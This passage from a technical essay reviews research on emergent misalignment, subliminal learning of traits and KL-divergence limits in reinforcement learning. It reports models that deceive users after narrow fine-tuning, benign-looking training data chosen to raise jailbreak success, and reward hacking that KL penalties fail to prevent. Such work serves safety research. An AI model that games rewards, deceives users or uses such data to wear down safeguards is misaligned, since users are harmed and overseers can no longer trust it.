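Emergent misalignment is harder to understand after the fact than over-refusal. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived users and expressed hostile preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) summarises two controls that did not show the effect. One used secure code, and the other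 used insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose.

The rates vary a lot with the model and the data. In a later experiment, Olmo-3.1-32B gave coherent, misaligned answers 4.5% of the time after training on bad medical advice, measured on the eight free-form questions that became the standard test.

The educational control fits the kernel account because the same code after a different request belongs to a different state, so its gradient can differ. But the account also implies that the gradients of insecure code should align better with those of harmful answers than the gradients of secure code do.

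Reddy and colleagues tested this on the original 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure examples. For each example, they computed the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score ranks them no better than chance.

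| Model that supplied the gradients | Before insecure-code training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The paper's headline figure is 0.865, but the left column matters more for a forecast because it uses gradients at the starting parameters, which predict the first updates. In that column, the signal was weak for Qwen and in the wrong direction for Mistral. With 6,000 examples on each side, sampling noise in the AUC is only about 0.005, so it cannot by itself explain the Mistral result. Someone who computed these gradients before training would have had no good reason to expect trouble from the insecure code in particular. The right column describes what further training would do to a model that is already misaligned.

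The kernel may have changed during training until insecure code and harmful answers became linked. That would be consistent with the formula for each single update, but forecasts from the starting kernel would be useless here. Alternatively, the measurement may be too crude. Reddy and colleagues used gradients from only the last four transformer blocks and compressed them to 64 numbers per layer. The scores also depend heavily on the model. When the fine-tuned Qwen model supplied the gradients for Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC was 0.247, so secure code usually scored as more dangerous than insecure code.

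Gradient similarity works much better when the training examples are less remote from the prompts whose answers change. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson selected 100 harmless-looking training examples whose gradients were similar to those of harmful answers and dissimilar to those of safe ones. According to Reddy and colleagues, fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions. They contained nothing harmful, so a person checking the data for dangerous content would have passed them.

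Reddy and colleagues used the same idea to filter Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients aligned best with unsafe responses, computing the gradients on a small Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned for misalignment. The success rate of one automated attack then fell from 48% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe hardly helped. Removing 40% by gradient no longer gave any benefit for the Llama model. The gradient ranking seems useful for finding the most harmful examples, but it is not a general measure of how safe an example is.

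### Which prompts the misalignment reaches

A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some prompts than on others. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the original model's activations can be used to predict which prompts the training will affect. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and had another language model score the answers for harmfulness.

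The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more harmful the answers became. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The relation for a single prompt is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in bins of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. Open-ended prompts, which leave more room for harmful answers, also tended to lie closer to the three advice datasets. The researchers found no such tendency for the insecure-code dataset, so this confounder does not account for the results there.

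Distance in activations is related to the feature-similarity part of the tangent kernel, which gives a training prompt more influence on nearby prompts. But the distance does not account for the answers in the training data. The secure-code examples closely match the insecure ones in form, so their average activations should be almost the same, yet training on the secure examples does not cause misalignment. The distance can help predict where a change will appear, but it does not explain why the change is harmful. Li and colleagues did not test gradients, which also contain information about the answers.

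The format of the data mattered even when the content stayed the same. In one dataset, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and the model says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues rewrote this as a request for a function that returns the model's favourite music. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as conversation. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational versions. This fits the kernel account well, because the test questions were also conversational.

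Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, obtained a more modest result without averaging over bins. Activations before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts in alignment scores after fine-tuning. Test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts also had activation shifts more similar to the training prompts' shifts. This overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were at a middle layer, but only 26% at the last layer.

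The distance measure can fail when a prompt changes only slightly. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which left their meaning almost unchanged. Harmfulness scores for variants of the same question were spread over 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, and distance explained almost none of this variation. A direction they fitted in activation space predicted the scores better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but they fitted it to the fine-tuned model's answers, so it was not available before training.

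### Why training finds the broad solution

Many models would write insecure code, and they could range from harmless otherwise to harmful everywhere. As with the linear controller, the training data are consistent with all of them, so the outcome depends on which solution the training algorithm tends to find.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that fine-tuning is more likely to produce a broad solution, which makes the model harmful in general, than a narrow one, which makes it harmful only on code. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the broad solution is more stable, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. If this is right, harmful behaviour may spread partly because the broad solution fits the training examples more efficiently.

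Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run with equal or lower training loss but clearly better behaviour on other topics. On the larger sets of test questions, the largest such improvement was only about 2 to 4 points out of 100. This is consistent with a strong preference for the broad solution, but the search covered only one model, one dataset and one training objective, so it provides little evidence about what an explicit penalty for changes on other topics could achieve.

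Researchers have also proposed that fine-tuning activates a misaligned persona, a set of internal features that the model learned from pretraining text about malicious characters. In 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found such features and could increase or reduce misalignment by manipulating them. The gradient studies lack this kind of causal evidence. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice end up with almost the same misalignment direction in their activations.

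Li and colleagues dispute that one direction covers all cases. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on medical advice lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

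Their argument against personas is weaker. When they told models to act evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But it varied widely between models, from −0.66 for Olmo to +0.69 for Gemma. And a persona that fine-tuning has made easier to trigger could well appear most often on prompts resembling the training data. The persona and kernel accounts may describe the same change at different levels, with shared features as one reason gradients overlap.

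Some of what researchers measure as misalignment may be the loss of earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a dataset of human answers to chemistry questions. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but training on the most upvoted ones also caused some, even though good answers cannot have taught the models a preference for harm.

### A teacher's preference in a list of numbers

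In emergent misalignment, the training data contain something bad. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, and a "student" model trained on the remaining sequences still picks it up. The same happened with code, and the student can also acquire misaligned behaviour in this way.

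Cloud and colleagues backed this up with a theorem about a single gradient step. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and training has moved the teacher by a small amount $\delta$. Let $J$ contain the derivatives, at $\theta_0$, of the outputs that the student learns to match. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. One gradient step on half the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student by

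$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J^\top J \, \delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta \, \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step cannot move it away from the teacher's displacement, whatever the outputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. If the outputs are insensitive to the teacher's change, $J\delta$ is zero and the student learns nothing from them.

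A model with two weights shows why the shared start matters. Let the first weight $w_1$ be the strength of the trait, and let $0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2$ be the output that the student is trained to match. The teacher moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so its output is 0.6. A student that starts at (0, 0) has an output of 0, which training must raise. With a learning rate of 1, one step changes its weights by 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), and its trait rises from 0 to 0.36. A student that starts at (0, 1) also has no trait, but its output is 0.8, which training must lower. One step changes its weights by −0.2 × (0.6, 0.8), and its trait falls to −0.12. The difference between this student's output and the teacher's comes partly from their different starting weights, so reducing it need not reproduce what the teacher learned.

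Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, write the effect in terms of kernels. In their setting, which also goes back to Cloud and colleagues, a network has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no task. The teacher trains only on the digits. The student sees only images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs, yet it then classifies digits far better than chance. If the teacher took one step on digit $x_o$ and the student takes one on noise image $x_u$, the student's digit logits change by about

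$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T \, K(x_o, x_u)\, K(x_o, x_u)^\top \, \nabla_z \ell_T(x_o)$$

where $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate, $\ell_T$ is its loss, and $K$ is the kernel between the digit outputs and the extra ones. The kernel appears twice because the teacher's training first changes the extra outputs, and training on these then changes the student's digit outputs. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose removes any negative sign, so a negative overlap passes on the digit skill as well as a positive one.

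This explanation also predicts that little of the teacher's change can reach the student through only a few extra outputs, and that all the transfer must go through the layers that both sets of outputs share. Experiments by Li and colleagues supported both predictions. The researchers also explain, less rigorously, why noise teaches the student better than real images do. They argue that noise excites all directions in the network's features, so it always overlaps with the digits to some extent.

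The theorem covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's displacement. A larger displacement makes the signal clearer at first, but the student may recover a smaller share of it. Using 100 random seeds in the digit setting, *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the alignment lasted.

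The theorem fits language models less well. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Students acquired the trait when training changed only LoRA's added weights and used the Adam optimiser. Training all the weights did not pass on the trait, and neither did plain gradient descent, even when it reached a similarly low loss. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so its guarantee of a non-negative effect evidently allows effects too small to notice.

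That paper proposes instead that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations that imitates the teacher's trait. The gradients of the teacher's data contained a weak signal in this direction. Unlike the theorem, this explanation covers teachers that get their trait from a system prompt. Such a teacher's parameters have not moved, so the theorem's $\delta$ is zero and the student has no displacement to follow.

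### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student trains on targets that the teacher wrote or computed. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed in October that a student can also learn from scores alone. The student writes lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scores each list by the probability it assigns to that list. The student trains on these scores with GRPO and receives no text from the judge.

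Kim and Choi trained pairs of students from the same starting point, using judges with different preferences. For example, one student's judge preferred elephants and the other's preferred tigers. They measured the preference margin $B$, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second in a set of answers. Transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in $B$. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge type, kind of list and animal pair, but two failed a check before training. Transfer towards the judge's animal was statistically established in 17 of the other 46, including some in which the student wrote only numbers.

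The effects are small. A typical transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs by about 7% between the students. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two of the 12 combinations tested, which could be chance. The cause is clearer, because when Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, transfer disappeared in both combinations they tried, although the students' policies moved as far as before.

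For one update, the first-order formula gives

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_c A(c)\, \nabla_\theta B \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(c)$$

where $A(c)$ is the standardised score of list $c$. A judge can pass on its preference only if the lists it favours happen to be those whose gradients also raise the margin. Measured before training, this alignment correlated with the eventual transfer at 0.49 across 35 combinations. Among fine-tuned judges that differed only in their random seed, the correlation was 0.65. But the combination with the largest positive alignment showed no detectable transfer, and another transferred towards the judge's animal despite a negative alignment.

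Kim and Choi traced much of the forecast's failure to changes in the gradients during training. Late in training, the sign of the alignment matched the sign of the final transfer in only 51 of 102 cases. When they recalculated the gradient of the margin at saved checkpoints and combined it with the parameters' actual movement, they got the direction of change right in 59 of 60 intervals, so the linear approximation held over short stretches. Adam's update was also distributed differently from the ordinary gradient. One path through the network's early layers carried 76% to 85% of the ordinary gradient but at most 13% of Adam's update, and blocking that path did not stop the transfer.

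Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists each animal was associated with a bias towards larger or smaller numbers. Telling a judge that it hated the animal left most of the number bias in place. Word association therefore explains much of the signal in a judge's scores, but the kernel is needed to explain why those scores affect a particular student.

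As in the original experiments, transfer required related models. When the judge came from another model family, its scores still revealed its animal, but it favoured different lists, and the experiments did not establish transfer for any of these combinations. The same was true of larger judges, even those from the student's own family.

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with a liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 updates, they established transfer in 6 of 12 combinations. The student moved towards the judge's disposition in four of these. In the other two, it started towards the disposition but reversed during training and ended up moving away. The three combinations with the weakest initial alignment showed no transfer, and the other nine started in the direction the alignment predicted. The effect on behaviour was again slight. The choices implied by the students'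 probabilities shifted towards the judge's disposition by at most one percentage point.

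## Limits on policy change that are averaged over visited states

Training can change a policy at states the agent has never visited, so one precaution is to limit how much each update can change the policy. Several standard reinforcement learning algorithms do this, mainly to keep training stable. They usually measure the change by KL divergence, averaged over states the agent has visited.

### KL divergence with two actions

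For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the KL divergence at a state $s$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose an update raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of action 2 to 0.4. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020$. If the update instead raises the probability of action 1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.51.

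The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. If an action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.20, the divergence is 0.22 with the old policy first and 0.88 with the new policy first. The second version weights each action by its new probability, so it gives more weight to an action that has become common.

### The bound in TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used KL divergence to work out when an update is certain not to lower the expected return. The difficulty is that a new policy visits different states from the old one. Let $L_\pi(\pi')$ be the return the new policy would earn if it still visited each state as often as the old policy did, which one can estimate from the old policy's data. The true return $\eta(\pi')$ then satisfies

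$$\eta(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')(s), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. One of their proofs runs the two policies side by side and assumes that they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at every state. $L$ already accounts for the first time they differ, so the error comes only from runs where they differ at least twice, and it is proportional to $\alpha^2$. The assumption has to cover states the old policy rarely reached, because the new policy may reach them more often. This is why the bound contains a maximum over all states.

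An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update would never lower the expected return if it knew the exact advantages, but its steps would be tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600. A maximum divergence of 0.01 would therefore subtract 396 from the guaranteed return, while $L$ can exceed the old return by at most 100.

### From the largest divergence to an average

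The practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and the maximum with an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')(s)\big] \le \delta$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ describes how often the old policy visits each state, and the algorithm estimates the average from the states in its batch. Limiting the maximum instead would impose a constraint at every state, which is too many to solve for, and the maximum is also hard to estimate from samples. Schulman and colleagues call the limit on the average a heuristic approximation, and they set $\delta$ to 0.01 in all their robot experiments.

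"Trust Region Policy Optimization" could compare limits on the average and maximum policy change across states only on cart-pole, an easy task in which a six-parameter policy balances a pole on a cart. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and the paper concluded that the average has a similar effect. This is reasonable evidence about learning speed and reward on a small task, but not about behaviour at states the agent rarely or never visits, since those states hardly affect the reward.

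Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, later gave the average a theoretical basis. They proved that an update within the limit can lower the expected return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon' = 1$, this comes to 1,400. With the same $\epsilon'$, no update whatsoever could lower the return by more than 100, so the guarantee is empty at the settings people use.

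Limiting the average policy change over visited states can be enough to bound the change in return, because the states a policy reaches depend on its actions. If the new policy matches the old one at every state the old one visits, both visit the same states and earn the same return, whatever the new policy would do elsewhere. The bound therefore applies to return in the training environment, but not if somebody later changes the environment or starts the agent in a new state. The same is true of the safety constraints of Achiam and colleagues, which limit the expected total of some harm, such as damage to a robot.

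### What an average of 0.01 permits

The limit on average divergence weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The table shows the largest share of visits that could be to states where the policy changes by a given amount in a single update, if the policy stayed the same at all other states.

| Probability of action 1, before and after | KL divergence | Largest share of visits within a limit of 0.01 |
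|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 49% |
| 0.001 and 0.20 | 0.22 | 4.6% |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.51 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.15% |

The limit allows a divergence of up to 100 at a state that accounts for one visit in 10,000. Even the near-complete reversal in the last row is a divergence of only 6.9, so the limit does not restrict such a state in practice. A batch of 1,000 steps would also miss the state about 90% of the time, and the average computed from that batch would then not include it. A state the agent never visits has a weight of zero, so the limit does not apply to it.

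The limit also applies to each update separately. Even at a state that has all the weight in the average, about twenty updates with a divergence of 0.01 each can raise an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.999.

Shared parameters may still keep the policy from changing much at unvisited states. In the example with five states, the agent visits only V, and the unvisited state U1 has a kernel of 0.8 with V. If action 1 has a probability of 0.5 at both states, a divergence limit of 0.01 lets the logit at V move by about 0.28. The logit at U1 then moves by 0.23, which produces a divergence of only 0.006. *RL's Razor* found that divergence on the new task predicts average forgetting elsewhere, which suggests that this restraint is common in real networks.

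But the limit can fail badly to restrain changes at unvisited states when the policy is already confident at the visited ones. The late updates raised the probability of action 1 from 0.999 to 0.9999 at V and from 0.20 to 0.61 at U4. The divergence was 0.0014 at V and 0.36 at U4, about 250 times as large. Using the full limit of 0.01 at V would push the probability at U4 above 0.999. The limit doesn't restrict changes at U2 at all, because U2 depends on a different weight from V.

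### Clipping in PPO

PPO, the simpler successor to TRPO, drops the explicit limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use the ratio $r = \pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$ between the new and old probabilities of each sampled action. For an action with estimated advantage $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(r A,\; \mathrm{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

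where $\epsilon$ is now the clipping range, typically 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding increases once it reaches 0.6. If the action was bad, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.4.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared clipping with penalties on the divergence from the previous policy on seven simulated robot tasks. Clipping scored highest, at 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The best penalty scored 0.74, and using neither scored −0.39.

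Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy, but it does not limit the ratio or the KL divergence (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Updates for other samples keep changing the shared parameters, so a ratio can leave the range even after its own sample no longer contributes to the gradient. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) found that the ratios in PPO grew without bound on simulated robot tasks, while those in TRPO stayed bounded.

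PPO computes the ratio only for sampled actions at sampled states, so the policy can also change a lot while the ratio stays within the clipping range. Suppose a state has two actions, and the agent samples the one with probability 0.999 and gets a poor result. If the update lowers that probability to 0.80, the ratio is just above 0.8 and clipping has no effect, even though the other action's probability has risen 200-fold, from 0.001 to 0.20.

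### The penalty towards a reference model

The KL penalty in language-model training, weighted by $\beta$, measures the policy's divergence from a fixed reference, usually the starting model. It therefore includes drift that has built up over many updates, which a limit relative to the previous policy does not.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) gives GRPO's estimate of this divergence. For every token of every sampled response, GRPO computes $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model. The states are therefore the training prompts and the partial responses the model produced for them. A prompt outside the training set adds nothing to the penalty, however much the model's answers to it have changed.

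The penalty discourages policy change but does not cap it. According to RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the original controller from 2019 adjusted $\beta$ to keep the divergence near a target, while the current training code open-instruct uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. With that $\beta$, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.20 reduces the reward at that position by about 0.04. If the new token turns a failed answer into one that earns a reward of 1, the gain is far larger than the penalty.

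### Limits at each state

Applying the limit at each state separately can remedy the weakness of the average. *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Otto, Becker and colleagues, 2021) adds a final layer to policies that choose continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, from a normal distribution. The layer compares the network's output with the old policy's. If the two are too far apart, it replaces the output with the closest distribution inside the limit. For example, with a limit of 0.03 on the squared distance between the means, the layer takes a mean that has moved by one standard deviation and brings it back to 0.17 standard deviations from the old mean.

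The method worked about as well as PPO or better on five simulated robots. With a KL limit, its final return was 4,255 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,880 for standard PPO, and 5,510 on Humanoid, compared with 4,969. The two were about equal on Hopper.

Otto and colleagues say they would like to enforce the limit at every possible state but can do so only at states sampled from the current policy. The layer that enforces the limit would work on any input, but it requires the old policy's output. The old policy has its own layer, which requires the output of the policy before it, so the algorithm would have to store and run every earlier network. To avoid this, they train the network to imitate the layer's output at sampled states, but the network may not match that output at unvisited states.

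Several groups have adapted these ideas to language models, where a large change at one token can affect everything that follows. *TROLL* (2025) keeps the distribution at each token of a sampled response within a KL limit of the old policy. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the guarantee depends on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping does not control. Its method discards the whole response if any token exceeds the limit, because leaving only those tokens out of the loss would not bring the two policies closer together. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes account of a token's position, since an early change affects more of the response, and also limits the total change up to that token.

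*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves improvement bounds using both the maximum policy change over all states and the average change along sampled responses, and finds that the bound using the average is tighter for long responses. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) also writes the limit as an expectation over sampled responses. These refinements give better control over the model's behavior on its training prompts, but they do not extend the limit to prompts outside the training data.

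### Whether small changes make behaviour safer

The LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* traces how methods from REINFORCE to GRPO came to restrict changes in action probabilities, and argues that such limits may have an unintended safety benefit. A powerful optimiser might find a solution that scores well but horrifies its designer. In the post's example, a device told to get someone's mother out of a burning building does so by blowing the building up. If training has taught a model to carry people out through the front door, small changes in its action probabilities are unlikely to lead it to explosives, unless similar strategies have succeeded before.

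The post concedes that this makes such strategies less likely but doesn't rule them out, and that limiting changes in outcomes would be better than limiting changes in actions. A reply objects that the KL penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it prevents gibberish but still allows beautiful paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

A large change in behavior can produce only a small average divergence per token. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Suppose the reference model uses a certain hack in one response in 1,000, and training makes the model use it every time without otherwise changing how it writes. The total divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, or about 0.014 per token in a 500-token response. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also prevent much useful learning.

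The post's argument is stronger for strategies that start out extremely improbable. Making a strategy with a starting probability of $10^{-50}$ routine would take a divergence of 115. A KL limit is therefore a fair defence against behaviour that the reference model would almost never produce, but a poor one against misconduct that it already produces occasionally. In both cases, the calculation applies only to prompts on which the algorithm measures the divergence.

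The post also says that bizarre solutions were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are rare in language models. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence for the effect of KL limits, because language models are also larger and are first trained to imitate human text. The post gives both differences as possible explanations.

### Policies built to withstand later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues use the KL limit for a different purpose. They assume that somebody will fine-tune the model later, and that this will leave it within a KL ball, the set of all policies whose average divergence from the original is at most $\rho$. Their method, FRPO, trains the original model so that even the worst policy in the ball still earns a high reward. For a fixed setting $\lambda$, this amounts to maximising

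$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big]$$

minus the usual penalty towards the reference model. The exponential gives extra weight to responses with low rewards, which later fine-tuning might make more common. Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 in 90% of responses and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it scores only 0.45, compared with 0.8 for the first. As $\lambda$ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average and FRPO becomes GRPO.

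To check how large the ball should be, they fine-tuned a safety-trained Mistral model in 48 ways, varying the data, the learning rate and the number of trainable weights. Most runs ended at a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token, and beyond 0.3 the model's helpfulness collapsed. Across these settings, models trained with FRPO kept more of their safety reward than those trained with GRPO. The FRPO models also refused more harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. They learned the mathematics as well as the GRPO models did, so changing less during fine-tuning doesn't alone explain why they stayed safer.

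The clearest figures come from a model that first learned mathematics and then programming:

| Training in mathematics | MATH500 before programming | MATH500 after | Programming (MBPP+) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 10$ | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

The improvement is large, though even the best version lost 8.5 points. Sabbaghi and colleagues average the divergence over prompts instead of limiting it at each one, because fine-tuning has to change the model substantially on the prompts it is meant to improve. The worst policy in the ball can therefore concentrate its whole change on a few prompts, and FRPO protects against such a change only to the extent that the change lowers the average reward. A disastrous change on a very rare prompt barely lowers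 that average, and prompts absent from FRPO's own training data aren't included in it.

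## Prescribing action probabilities at chosen unvisited states

An average over visited states leaves out unvisited ones, so someone who knows what the agent should do at an unvisited state may prefer to prescribe the action's probability there directly. In 2021, Varga and colleagues proposed an algorithm that predicts how the next update will change the policy at the chosen state, then adds made-up data to the batch to bring the probability to the prescribed value.

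The idea comes from machines with known limits. An engineer knows, without any training data, that a robot arm at the end of its range gains nothing by pushing further.

### The algorithm

The designer lists some states $s_1, \dots, s_m$, which Varga and colleagues call safe states. For each one, the designer picks an action $a_j$ and the probability $c_j$ that the policy should give it. Each episode then has five steps:

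1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm records states, actions and returns, as in ordinary REINFORCE.
2. Theorem 4 predicts how far this batch would move the probability of $a_j$ at each safe state. Call this movement $b_j$.
3. The algorithm solves for an artificial return $G_j$ at each safe state that makes up the difference between the predicted and the prescribed probability.
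4. It adds the triples $(s_j, a_j, G_j)$ to the batch, as if the agent had been there, taken the action and earned that return.
5. It runs the normal REINFORCE update on the enlarged batch.

Step 3 is a system of linear equations, one for each safe state:

$$\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{m} M_{jk}\, G_k = c_j - \pi(a_j \mid s_j) - b_j, \qquad M_{jk} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a_j \mid s_j) \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

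The right-hand side is the change still needed after the real data have had their effect. The left-hand side is the change that the artificial returns produce. The algorithm has to find them all together, because a made-up sample at one safe state also moves the policy at the others. (The equation in the paper leaves out the learning rate $\alpha$, but the returns depend on it.)

Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee that the system has a unique solution, although Varga and colleagues write that it does. If a state has two actions and the designer prescribes a probability for both, one equation repeats the other when the probabilities add up to 1, and no returns can satisfy both equations when they don't.

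### One safe state, worked through

With one safe state, the system reduces to a single division:

$$G = \frac{c - \pi(a \mid s) - b}{\alpha M}$$

In the example with five states, the agent samples action 1 at V and gets a return of 1, with a learning rate of 1. Suppose the designer wants the probability of action 1 at the unvisited state U1 to stay at 0.50. The formula predicts that the batch will raise it by $b = 0.100$. The gradient of the probability at U1 has a squared length of $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, and dividing by the current probability of 0.5 gives $M = 0.125$. The artificial return is therefore

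$$G = \frac{0.50 - 0.50 - 0.100}{0.125} = -0.8$$

The algorithm adds a sample in which the agent took action 1 at U1 and got −0.8. The real sample moves the weights by (0.5, 0, 0) and the artificial one by (−0.32, −0.24, 0). Together they change the logit at U1 by $0.8 \times 0.18 - 0.6 \times 0.24 = 0$, so the constraint holds exactly.

The table also shows what happens if training continues until V reaches 0.999, with the algorithm holding U1 at 0.50 throughout.

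| State | Before | One ordinary update | One constrained update | V at 0.999, ordinary | V at 0.999, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (visited) | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| U1 (constrained) | 0.500 | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.996 | 0.500 |
| U2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |
| U3 | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.016 | 0.00001 |
| U4 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

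The agent can still learn at V, though more slowly at first. But the artificial samples also change the policy at U2, which ordinary training left unchanged. Action 1 has all but disappeared there, because the second weight had to become strongly negative to hold the probabilities at U1 in place. The constraint also doesn't protect U4 in the long run, although U4 has the same kernel with V as U1 does. A designer who cares about U2 or U4 has to constrain those states as well.

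The prediction is less accurate when the constraint requires a large change. The formula gives a return of 2.8 for bringing U1 to 0.95 in one update, but the actual update only brings it to 0.86. If the agent samples action 1 at V again in the next episode, the algorithm calculates a new return and brings U1 to 0.93.

### Inequalities and regions

Often it is enough for an action to have at least a certain probability. Varga and colleagues then replace the equals sign in the system with "at least" and look for the smallest returns that satisfy it:

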